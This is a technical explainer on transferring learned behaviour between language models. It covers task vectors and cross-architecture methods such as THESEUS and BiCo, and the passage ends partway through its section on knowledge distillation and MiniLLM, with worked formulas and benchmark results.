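# Six ways to transfer behaviour between language models: task vectors, distillation, proxy tuning, steering vectors, Patchscopes and activation intervention

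## What does it mean to transfer a behaviour between models?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first pre-train it on trillions of words of general text, which produces a base model that continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. They then post-train it to answer questions, decline some requests or work through a problem in steps, and the result is called a post-trained model. Post-training uses worked examples, comparisons of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a grader rewards the good ones. Transferring a behaviour means giving one model, the target, something that another model, the source, has learned, without repeating the original training.

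Six methods either transfer behaviour between models or serve as comparisons for those that do: task vectors, knowledge distillation, proxy tuning, steering vectors, Patchscopes and activation intervention. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who compare the six in a table, use "behaviour" and "capability" interchangeably. They mean a reproducible property of what a model does, such as step-by-step reasoning. It must persist through small changes in the wording of the question and the prompt, so one lucky answer does not count. The definition does not specify how the model acquired the ability, so a transfer may only bring out something the target model could already do.

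### The cost of repeating post-training

Few developers publish how much computing time post-training takes. The Allen Institute for AI does so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights. Weights are the learned numbers that define a model and stay fixed while it runs. At each size, the institute trained one base model and derived several post-trained models from it, including a Think variant that reasons at length before it answers and an Instruct variant that answers directly. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, with 47 days for pre-training and 9 for post-training. The nine days include repeated runs of the same stage, because the team could not tell beforehand which settings would suit the new base model. For the stage that uses worked examples, they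 tried four learning rates in parallel.

Training a model to reason makes post-training use much more energy. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimated that the final post-training runs of the larger Think model used 98,464 kilowatt-hours, about 17 times the 5,659 used for the Instruct model of the same size. Generating trial answers for reinforcement learning accounted for 87 per cent of the Think figure. That figure is still much smaller than the 1.5 million kilowatt-hours used to produce the model both variants started from.

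Post-training takes far more computing time than the final training runs suggest. In every stage, more than 91 per cent of the computing time went on development (failed runs, comparisons, searches for good settings), or about ten hours for each hour of final training. It is less clear how much of that work a developer must repeat for the next model. Ettinger and colleagues worked out their recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it quickly to the larger one.

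Even with a good training recipe, developers still have to repeat the final runs. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, point out that every new version of a pre-trained model needs post-training again, and that anyone who adapted the old version to a particular language or field has to repeat that work too. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) addresses the same problem, partly for organisations that have few resources for retraining.

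### How a transformer produces the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) gives the vocabulary size of the smaller Olmo 3 Think model as 100,278.

To produce one token, the model first looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token in the text so far. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it on, which *A Geometric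 Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that the layers use to pass information to one another and that does no processing itself.

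After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector at the final position (the step written LN below) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logits $z$. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Raising a token's logit by 1 therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by $e$, about 2.7. Finally, the program samples a token from these probabilities, as in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). It appends the token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

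### Weights, activations and logits

This computation offers three places to make a change.

The weights are the contents of all the matrices, including $W_U$. Changing them affects every input, but the altered model performs the same operations as the old one. However, weight changes can only be added to matrices of the same shape. The larger Olmo 3 has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so we can't simply add weight changes from the 7-billion-parameter model, whose matrices have different shapes.

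Activations are the vectors that the model computes for a particular input, such as the residual stream after layer 10. The space of such vectors is the latent space. One changes activations by adding something to them while the model runs, and the original behaviour returns when one stops adding it. Size is again an obstacle, since a vector of 4,096 numbers cannot be added to one of 5,120. Even when the sizes match, the two-hundredth number in one model's vector need not correspond to the two-hundredth number in another's. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Moving an activation between models therefore generally requires some translation.

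Logits come at the end of a model's computation, so changing them requires access only to the target's output scores. The two models can differ in width and depth, but their vocabularies must match. If entry 5,000 stands for "river" in one model and for a comma in the other, adding their scores produces nonsense.

Balasubramanian and colleagues sort transfer methods by these same places, which they call weight space, output space and latent space. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of adapting a single model and groups them differently, by whether they change the model's weights, input or activations. This scheme includes prompting, which the April 2026 comparison does not treat as a separate method. A prompt is very easy to reuse with another model, but it helps only if the new model responds to it as the old one did.

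### Taking a difference and applying it

Most of the methods follow one plan, which Balasubramanian and colleagues break into two steps. Take two variants of a source, one that shows the behaviour and one that lacks it, and compute the difference between them. Then apply that difference to the target. One can write the plan as

$$T' = T + \alpha\,A(S_{+} - S_{-})$$

where $S_{+}$ and $S_{-}$ are the source with and without the behaviour, $T$ is the target before the transfer and $T'$ the target after it. Depending on the method, all of these are weights, logits or activations. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. $A$ is an alignment map, a function, usually linear, that translates activations of one model into those of another; it drops out wherever source and target already match.

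Task vectors are the simplest case. Lin and colleagues subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 3.0 8B base model from those of its post-trained version, Llama 3.0 8B Instruct, and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. This raised the Llama 3.1 base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, from 56.6 to 79.8 per cent without further training. Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 scored 86.5 per cent.

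Proxy tuning applies the same subtraction to logits. At every token, it subtracts the logits of an untuned model from those of a tuned one, both typically small, and adds the difference to the logits of a larger target model. Steering vectors apply the subtraction to activations, usually with the same model as source and target, so strictly speaking nothing moves between models. Activation intervention uses $A$ to carry such a change in activations over to a second model.

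The two variants of the source can differ in model or in prompt. In a model-driven difference, two models, such as a base model and its post-trained version, receive the same input. In a prompt-driven difference, one model receives two prompts. For example, both prompts might contain the same arithmetic question, but one asks for the answer alone and the other adds "Let's think step by step". The weights are the same for both prompts, so any difference in the activations must come from the wording. A task vector can never be prompt-driven because it is a difference in weights, and subtracting a model's weights from themselves gives zero.

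The choice of pair affects what the difference contains. A prompt pair is easy to create, but it can isolate only what a prompt already elicits from the source. A model pair can capture behaviour that no prompt brings out reliably, but it requires a source that has already been post-trained. It also captures everything else that post-training changed. For instance, models trained on mathematics often learn to put the final answer in a box, and the difference between such a model and its base model may contain that habit along with the reasoning.

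Distillation has a source and a target, but it does not fit the plan exactly because it involves no subtraction. It trains a student model to imitate a teacher's output probabilities, and *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a special case of fine-tuning on targets that the teacher produces. The student learns from the teacher's whole output, and training produces the change in its weights.

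Patchscopes inspects what an activation contains. It copies the activation from one run of a model into another run, possibly of a different model, which then generates text describing the contents. This transfers information, but the target model does not acquire a lasting behaviour or, in the method's ordinary use, even a temporary skill.

### Five criteria for comparing the methods

Balasubramanian and colleagues compare methods on five criteria, including where a method makes its change (weights, logits or latent space) and whether it works without labelled data. Labelled data are examples that someone has marked with a correct answer or as showing or lacking the behaviour. Their table also records whether a transfer works between models of different sizes, and whether its developers used extrinsic evaluation. Extrinsic evaluation means judging a transfer by performance on a real task,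 such as the share of mathematics problems solved, rather than by rougher signs of success, such as whether a stock phrase of refusal appears in the answer.

The paper doesn't define the remaining criterion, "fixed compute". The entries fit the reading that generating a token takes about as much compute after the transfer as before it. Only proxy tuning fails, and the paper criticises methods of that type because they must run several models for each token. The criterion can't mean low compute overall, because distillation passes even though the paper criticises it for the compute needed to train each new student.

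| Method | Place of the change | Works without labelled data | Fixed compute | Works across sizes | Extrinsic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | Weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowledge distillation | Weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy tuning | Logits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steering vectors | Latent space | No | Yes | No | No |
| Patchscopes | Latent space | No | Yes | Yes | No |
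| Activation intervention | Latent space | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| UNLOCK | Latent space | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

UNLOCK, in the bottom row, comes from the same paper as the table and uses a linear alignment map to carry an activation difference from one model to another. It is the only method with "yes" in all four columns, because the table was designed to distinguish it from earlier work and the columns were chosen accordingly. The columns still cover things that anyone choosing a method would want to know. The entries need more care, because each of the six older methods is represented by a single paper, and a "no" may reflect what one team did rather than a limit of the method. Several entries are open to dispute, chiefly those on labelled data, compute and evaluation.

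## How do task vectors move a behaviour through the weights?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and nothing else, so the difference between the weights before and after contains everything the model learned. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this difference a task vector. If $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the full list of weights before fine-tuning on some task and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the list afterwards, then

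$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

The second formula adds the vector to a model with weights $\theta$. Researchers usually pick the strength $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-out examples. Adding $\tau$ to the original model at full strength ($\lambda = 1$) just reproduces the fine-tuned model. The method becomes useful when researchers change $\lambda$, combine several vectors or add a vector to a different model that never had the fine-tuning. They still need to produce the fine-tuned model first through ordinary training, usually on labelled data.

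If fine-tuning on task A moves a model's three weights from (0.5, −0.2, 1.0) to (0.6, −0.2, 0.7), the task vector is the difference, (0.1, 0, −0.3). Adding half of it to the original weights gives (0.55, −0.2, 0.85). Subtracting all of it from them, which Ilharco and colleagues call negation, gives (0.4, −0.2, 1.3) and should make the model worse at A. If task B has the vector (0, 0.4, 0.1), adding both vectors to the original weights gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.8). The first weight then matches the model fine-tuned on A and the second matches the model fine-tuned on B, but the third is a compromise, since A lowers it by 0.3 and B raises it by 0.1.

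Vectors can also form analogies. Suppose one has Amazon reviews marked as positive or negative, but only unmarked reviews from Yelp. One takes the vector for judging Amazon reviews and adds the difference between two further vectors, which come from training the model simply to predict Yelp text and Amazon text:

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp, sentiment}} \approx \tau_{\text{Amazon, sentiment}} + (\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}})$$

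Here, "task vector" always means a difference in weights. Research on prompting also uses the term for an activation that a model computes from worked examples in its prompt. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies these activations and transfers them from a larger model to a smaller one.

### The first experiments

Many of the early tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best, so fine-tuning it on a new task adds no new weights. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, including recognising traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. They then added the task vectors together and compared the combined models with the models fine-tuned for each task alone. Models with two vectors averaged 98.9 per cent of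 the single-task models' accuracy, and the best model with all eight reached 91.2 per cent.

The same team used a task vector to make the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned a copy on toxic internet comments until 57 per cent of its outputs were toxic, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, or from 48 to 8 of the 1,000 outputs that an automatic classifier judged for each model. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the direction of the change matters. Training the model directly to do badly on toxic text also removed the toxic outputs, but it ruined the model, raising perplexity above ten billion. Fine-tuning on harmless comments reduced toxic outputs only to 1.8 per cent.

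Analogies gave smaller gains. In T5, a family of text-to-text language models, the Yelp analogy raised the smallest model's accuracy from 88.6 to 89.9 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent for fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. It added only 0.1 percentage points in the largest T5 model tested, which had little room to improve.

### Why adding vectors can work

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so adding two weight changes may not add the two skills. Ilharco and colleagues noticed that vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, meaning they point in almost unrelated directions. This helps, but two unrelated weight changes can still disturb the same outputs.

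What addition needs, according to Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, is weight disentanglement. A model $f$ has this property for a set of tasks if its output on an input $x$ splits into separate parts:

$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_t \lambda_t\tau_t\Big) = g_0(x) + \sum_t g_t(x;\,\lambda_t\tau_t)$$

Each $g_t$ is zero for inputs outside task $t$, and $g_0$ covers inputs that belong to no task. The satellite vector therefore has no effect when the input is a picture of a traffic sign. This condition nearly restates that addition works, and the paper shows that the two are equivalent. Its experiments on where the property comes from are more informative.

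An earlier explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the model behaves like a linear function of them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing a small CLIP model with its linear approximation and adding all eight vectors. Average accuracy fell from 71.4 to 57.1 per cent, so the nonlinear part of the model contributes to the result. They also measured how often adding a second vector changes the model's predictions on the first vector's task. These changes were rare close to the pre-trained weights but common once the scaling factors exceeded 1. Models with random weights lacked this separation between tasks, which suggests that pre-training creates it. Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start strengthened the separation, and the sum of eight vectors then reached 76.5 per cent.

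Whether vectors interfere also depends on how the tasks are related. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell odd from even digits in coloured images. In some datasets, the colour indicated whether the digit was odd or even. They added the first task's vector at full strength and searched for the best strength for the second task's vector.

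When the colour cue was present in one dataset and absent in the other, the combined model scored 91.8 and 88.4 per cent on the two tasks. When both datasets had the same cue, it scored 95.6 and 92.5. When the cue pointed in opposite directions, the scores dropped to 79.5 and 62.5. Subtraction worked better with opposite cues, where removing the second vector cut accuracy on the second task to 5 per cent and left the first at 94. With matching cues, no subtraction strength removed the second skill without harming the first.

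Li and colleagues also proved a rule that fits these results. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two tasks, adding the second vector succeeds when its strength is at least about $1 - \rho$, so closely aligned tasks need very little of it. The proof covers a single-layer transformer and tasks with two possible answers. They checked its predictions by making Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, unlearn material.

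### Why the models have to match

A task vector can be added only to weight matrices of the same shape. Padding a smaller vector with zeros makes it fit larger matrices, but places the changes arbitrarily. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) reports one test in which a padded vector lowered a slightly wider vision model's average accuracy from 58.8 to 58.5 per cent.

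Equal shapes don't guarantee that a task vector will work in another model, because models from separate pre-training runs may store the same feature in different places, as with activations. In the toy example, the third weight of another model might have the same function as the first weight of the original.

Two teams tested this on a pair of vision models with identical architectures but different pre-training data. Rinaldi and colleagues found that plain addition raised the target's average accuracy from 60.3 to 60.6 per cent. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered accuracy from 62.2 to 54.2 per cent. The results probably differ because Rinaldi's team tuned the scaling factor on validation data, while Son and Jung's team left it at 1. A badly aligned vector does little harm when the scaling factor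 is small. Fine-tuning the target directly gave about 92 per cent in both cases.

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint mostly avoid the problem, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and leaves each feature roughly where it was. *Reasoning Vectors* (Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025) cites linear mode connectivity, the observation that when two models are fine-tuned from the same starting point, the models on the straight line between their weights usually perform well too. This makes it plausible that addition will work but doesn't guarantee it, because adding the difference between the two models to a third produces weights that are not on that line. In practice the starting points can differ somewhat, as the transfer from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1 showed.

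### THESEUS: matching what the update does

Rinaldi and colleagues define a task vector by its effect on the activations. Their method, THESEUS, looks for an update that has the same effect in the target model, even if the two models' matrices have different shapes. It treats each layer's matrices separately and doesn't train the target.

The method first computes the source's task vector $\tau_A$ for a given matrix. It then runs calibration examples through the source and the target, both without the fine-tuning, and records the activations that enter and leave the corresponding matrix in each. The recorded inputs are $H_A$ and $H_B$, with one row per token. If the models split an input into different numbers of tokens, interpolation gives $H_A$ and $H_B$ the same number of rows.

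Next comes the translation between the two sets of activations. THESEUS finds the matrix $T$ that brings the source's activations as close as possible to the target's without stretching them:

$$\min_T \lVert H_A T - H_B\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad TT^\top = I$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. One multiplies $H_A^\top$ by $H_B$, factors the product into $U\Sigma V^\top$ by singular value decomposition, and takes $T = UV^\top$. Doing this once for the inputs and once for the outputs gives the maps $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$, and the transported vector is

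$$\tau_B = T_{\text{out}}^\top\,\tau_A\,T_{\text{in}}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $T_{\text{in}}$ translates the target's activation into the source's coordinates, $\tau_A$ computes the change fine-tuning would have made there, and $T_{\text{out}}^\top$ translates that change back into the target's coordinates. Suppose $\tau_A$ adds 0.3 times the source's first input to its first output, and the target represents the same two features in its third input and second output. Then $\tau_B$ has 0.3 in row two, column three. Real maps work the same way but mix many coordinates at once.

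The ban on stretching matters because a few calibration examples leave many directions unobserved, and an unconstrained fit can greatly enlarge the vector in those directions. With one batch of 32 images, such a fit cut the wider vision model's accuracy from 58.8 to 42.4 per cent, whereas THESEUS raised it to 64.6 per cent.

The last step is to add $\tau_B$ to the target, scaled by a factor that Rinaldi and colleagues chose on validation data. Skipping the search for the best factor lowers accuracy only slightly. In one comparison, accuracy was 71.2 per cent with a factor of 1 and 73.3 per cent with a factor of 2.

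THESEUS itself handles only differences in width. For models with different numbers of layers, the team expanded the 12-layer source to 24 layers by inserting averages of neighbouring layers. This reduced the source's classification accuracy before fine-tuning to 8.5 per cent, but the vector computed from the expanded models still improved the target.

### BiCo: aligning activations and gradients

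Son and colleagues start from how training builds a task vector. In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ by

$$-\eta\, g_i\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the input activation, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g_i$ the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if output $i$ changed. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of −2 and an input of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.1. A task vector is the sum of thousands of such products. One side of it therefore follows the coordinates of the input activations and the other those of the output gradients.

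BiCo uses the same Procrustes calculation and final formula as THESEUS, but computes the output map from gradients instead of output activations. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the two untouched models, and adds the result without a scaling factor. The calibration examples for these classification tasks need labels because gradients require a measure of error. The derivation is idealised, since the fine-tuning used AdamW, which rescales every step.

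The gradients make a large difference. In tests with 100 calibration images on the two vision models with identical architectures, aligning only the inputs gave an accuracy of 61.2 per cent, slightly below the untouched target's 62.2. Aligning only the outputs by gradient gave 70.5, and aligning both gave 79.7.

Anyone with labelled calibration images could also train the target on them. Son and colleagues compared this with BiCo on the wider vision model, using five images per class. BiCo scored 78.5 per cent and training scored 67.2 per cent. But they allowed only one training step, to match the compute used by BiCo's passes, and someone who wanted the best model from those images would train for longer.

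### How close the transfers come to full fine-tuning

The vision tests use versions of CLIP built on vision transformers (ViT), which cut an image into patches and treat each as a token. ViT-B/16 is the smallest model, ViT-B/16+ is a wider version of it, and ViT-L/14 is wider and deeper. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, over eight image tasks or five language tasks.

| Source and target | Method and calibration examples | Untouched target | After transfer | Fully fine-tuned target |
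|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16+ | THESEUS, 1,600 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 90.4 |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16+ | BiCo, 100 | 57.7 | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 | THESEUS, 320 | 73.6 | 80.2 | 94.6 |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 | BiCo, 100 | 73.0 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| T5-3B to T5-Large | THESEUS, 3,200 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| T5-3B to T5-Large | BiCo, 200 | 71.1 | 76.1 | 86.8 |

For the transfer to ViT-L/14, Son and colleagues report an average of 70.29 per cent for the untouched target and 94.74 per cent after full fine-tuning. But their eight scores for the untouched target average 72.96 per cent, the figure used in the table. BiCo's gain is therefore about 10 points, not the 12.9 they report, and it closes a little under half of the gap to fine-tuning. In its own paper, THESEUS closes about a third.

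BiCo's gains varied widely between tasks. On handwritten digits, it raised ViT-L/14 from 86.6 to 98.3 per cent, close to the fine-tuned model's 99.7. On a set of 397 kinds of scene, it raised the model only from 73.8 to 74.7, while fine-tuning reached 82.4. Transfer also works from a larger model to a smaller one. BiCo raised ViT-B/16's average from 65.7 to 79.9 per cent when transferring from ViT-L/14.

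BiCo looks like the stronger method on vision models, though Son and colleagues' direct comparison probably overstates its advantage. They ran THESEUS without the tuned scaling factor, and it gained only 3.8 points on the wider model with 100 images, whereas Rinaldi and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.8 points with 32. Even so, BiCo's 76.5 per cent with 100 images is higher than the best figure in the THESEUS paper, which used 1,600 images.

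The T5 results have to be read differently because both teams moved only the vector for the encoder, the part of the model that reads text. They then trained a small new classifier on top of the encoder with the calibration examples, and did the same for the untouched target. The test therefore measures whether the vector makes the encoder's activations more useful for a task, which was mostly deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

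The benefit shrinks as the classifier gets more data. With 640 examples, THESEUS improved accuracy from 57.9 to 79.9 per cent, but with 3,200 it improved accuracy by only four percentage points. The two T5 models are also fairly similar, since both have 24 encoder layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. They differ in the sizes of the attention and feed-forward parts inside each layer.

Only one of these tests had a model write text. In it, Rinaldi and colleagues moved a summarisation vector from Flan-T5 to T5-v1.1, whose summaries then overlapped with the reference summaries 36.5 per cent more than the untouched model's did.

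### Large language models

Zbeeb and colleagues ran the clearest recent test on the kind of models people now use, with all the models the same size. They took two published versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the same school mathematics problems, one by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. They subtracted the first model's weights from the second's to cancel what both had learned from the problems and leave the contribution of reinforcement learning. They then added this "reasoning vector" to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model.

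On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 45.1 to 47.7 per cent and the one with 7 billion from 55.3 to 58.9. The paper emphasises larger gains of 4.9 and 5.0 points, but the modified models were also given the instruction "Think step by step" for those results. The team didn't test the unmodified models with that instruction, so the smaller gains are the fair comparison.

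On a set of hard logic and language puzzles, the smaller model's score rose from 6.7 to 16.9 per cent, while the larger model's rose by less than a point. Some of the smaller model's gain may be due to formatting, since answers also became more consistent in format. Subtracting the vector cut the smaller model's GSM8K score to 33.4 per cent. There was no random vector for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of that drop is specific to reasoning. All results come from single runs.

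Each model size had its own vector, and Zbeeb and colleagues require models to share an architecture, a tokenizer and, ideally, a pre-trained family. The subtitle of *Neural Incompatibility* (2025) calls the gap between sizes "unbridgeable" for transfers of this type. Gu and Chen (2025) accept in *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* that reusing weights directly across sizes is strongly limited. They instead transfer knowledge through activations and train a layer of the target model.

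*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) moves weight changes between language models of different sizes and families. It uses LoRA adapters, which store a weight change compactly as the product of two thin matrices. For each weight matrix, the method compares the main directions of the source and target models' original weights and projects the adapter from one set to the other, so it needs no calibration data.

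The experiments used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights and four multiple-choice benchmarks. The paper reports an average relative gain of 0.85 per cent for transferred adapters and 0.98 per cent for adapters trained directly on the target. However, the sixteen results in its main table average 0.67 per cent for transferred adapters and 1.32 per cent for directly trained ones, and two of the sixteen account for four-fifths of the total gain from transfer. Direct training adds only about one per cent, so these tests can hardly show whether a transfer succeeded.

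*Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from blending some of a large model's weights into a small one. The method matches units whose activations rise and fall together, then transfers the weights themselves rather than a task vector. Blending an 8-billion-weight Llama into a Malaysian model of 1 billion weights raised the smaller model's average score on five groups of exam questions in Malay from 41.7 to 44.5 per cent, and further training raised it to 46.5. The same procedure, including the further training, reached 45.9 per cent with a source of only 1 billion weights, so most of the improvement did not depend on the source being larger.

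Balasubramanian and colleagues' table marks task vectors as not transferable across model sizes. That is correct for the 2022 method, but THESEUS and BiCo can now transfer them across sizes for image classifiers and T5 encoders. The evidence for generative language models is still limited. None of these experiments moved a task vector for instruction following, refusal or step-by-step reasoning between chat models of different sizes.

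## How does distillation teach one model to act like another?

In distillation, developers train the target model (the student) until its outputs resemble those of the source model (the teacher). Unlike a task vector, which must be matched to the right weights in the target, distillation transfers no weights between the models. Training finds whatever weight changes the student needs, so the two models can differ in width, depth and architecture.

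### The training loop

At each step, the teacher and the student process the same text, for example a question and the first half of an answer, and each produces a list of probabilities for the next token. A formula called the loss measures the mismatch between the two lists as a single number. The training program adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower that number, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. It repeats this at many positions in many texts.

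The teacher's probabilities contain more information than a finished answer. After "The capital of Australia is", a written answer contains only "Canberra", while the probabilities also include a much higher value for "Sydney" than for "banana". Developers who have access only to the teacher's text, as is usual with commercial models, can train the student on that text instead. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls this black-box distillation, and calls training on the teacher's probabilities white-box distillation.

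In both versions, the student learns from the teacher's outputs, but the lasting change is in the student's weights. This is presumably why Balasubramanian and colleagues list distillation under weights in their table, although their review of earlier work puts it in a separate category.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. If the teacher gives token $j$ the probability $p_j$ and the student gives it $q_j$, then

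$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}\ \text{(forward)},\qquad D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_j q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}\ \text{(reverse)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48, so the first and third are good continuations and the second is a poor one. Two imperfect students score as follows, where lower is better.

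| Student | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.265 | 0.464 |
| Peaked | (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) | 0.586 | 0.409 |

Forward KL is lower for the flat student, and reverse KL is lower for the peaked one. The peaked student gives the third token a probability of only 0.08, while the teacher gives it 0.48, the same as the first. This adds 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.08) = 0.860 to forward KL, but the token's term in reverse KL is small and negative. The flat student puts a third of its probability on the poor token. This has little effect on forward KL, which weights that token by the teacher's probability of 0.04, but it adds 0.707 to reverse KL.

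The direction of the KL divergence would not matter if the student could match the teacher perfectly, but a much smaller student usually can't. Gu and colleagues argue that forward KL then does harm, because it trains the student to cover every acceptable answer to a question when one good answer is enough for most uses. There can be a huge number of acceptable answers, and a small model trained to cover them all will also give probability to text that the teacher would almost never write.

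### MiniLLM

Gu and colleagues built MiniLLM on this argument, and their method is the reference for distillation in the April 2026 table. MiniLLM minimises reverse KL over whole answers. Reverse KL is an average over the student's own distribution, so the student has to write the answers, and the teacher then scores them token by token. Training a model on text it generates itself is called on-policy training.

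On-policy training also removes exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. A student trained only on text from other sources never has to continue from its own mistakes during training. In use, it continues from its own text, so small errors can pile up. In a test with the smallest GPT-2 model, these errors kept accumulating in students trained by older methods, but stopped growing after about 150 tokens with MiniLLM.

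The student learns by policy gradient, a standard technique from reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ sampled from the student, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (R_t-1)\,\nabla\ln q(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Big],\qquad R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\ln\frac{p(y_{t'}\mid y_{<t'},x)}{q(y_{t'}\mid y_{<t'},x)}$$

$R_t$ acts as a reward for the token at position $t$. It adds up the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's for each token from $t$ to the end of the answer. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the token contributes ln 3, or about 1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.01, it contributes about −2.3. Training makes tokens with high rewards more likely. The −1 comes from differentiating the logarithm, and its effect averages out to zero.

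In this plain form, training goes wrong in several ways, and Gu and colleagues added a fix for each:

- Rewards from sampled tokens are noisy. MiniLLM calculates the immediate effect of each token exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary, and relies on sampling only for the effect on later tokens.
- Small students discover degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher rates as highly probable. MiniLLM therefore samples each token from a blend of 20 per cent teacher and 80 per cent student, and reweights the results to correct for the blending.
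- The summed reward favours short answers, to the point where students produce empty ones. MiniLLM divides the later rewards by the number of tokens left.

The smallest GPT-2 student scored 24.6 on the main test set with all the fixes, 23.7 without the exact calculation, 20.4 without the blending and 14.7 without the correction for length. The reverse KL still fell during the failed runs, so a falling loss is poor evidence that a student is improving.

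For the main experiments, the team used about 12,500 instructions with human-written answers. They fine-tuned each teacher on these, gave each student the same kind of fine-tuning before distillation, and mixed in ordinary pre-training text to preserve general abilities. The students came from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families and had between 120 million and 7 billion weights. The following results are for a 7-billion-weight LLaMA student and a 13-billion-weight teacher. Rouge-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, averaged here over five test sets. The other column shows GPT-4's rating of the answers as a percentage of its rating of the reference answers, averaged over three test sets.

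| Model | Rouge-L | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Student, fine-tuned on human answers only | 26.6 | 67.9 |
| Student, trained on the teacher's text | 27.5 | 69.2 |
| Student, forward KL on human answers | 27.5 | 69.0 |
| Student, MiniLLM | 29.7 | 71.2 |
| Teacher | 29.4 | 73.2 |

The MiniLLM student scores slightly higher than its teacher on word overlap, but GPT-4 rated the teacher higher on all three sets, and GPT-4's ranking is more believable. All of these models are long obsolete, but the combination of on-policy text and reverse KL has lasted.

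### Weaknesses of reverse KL

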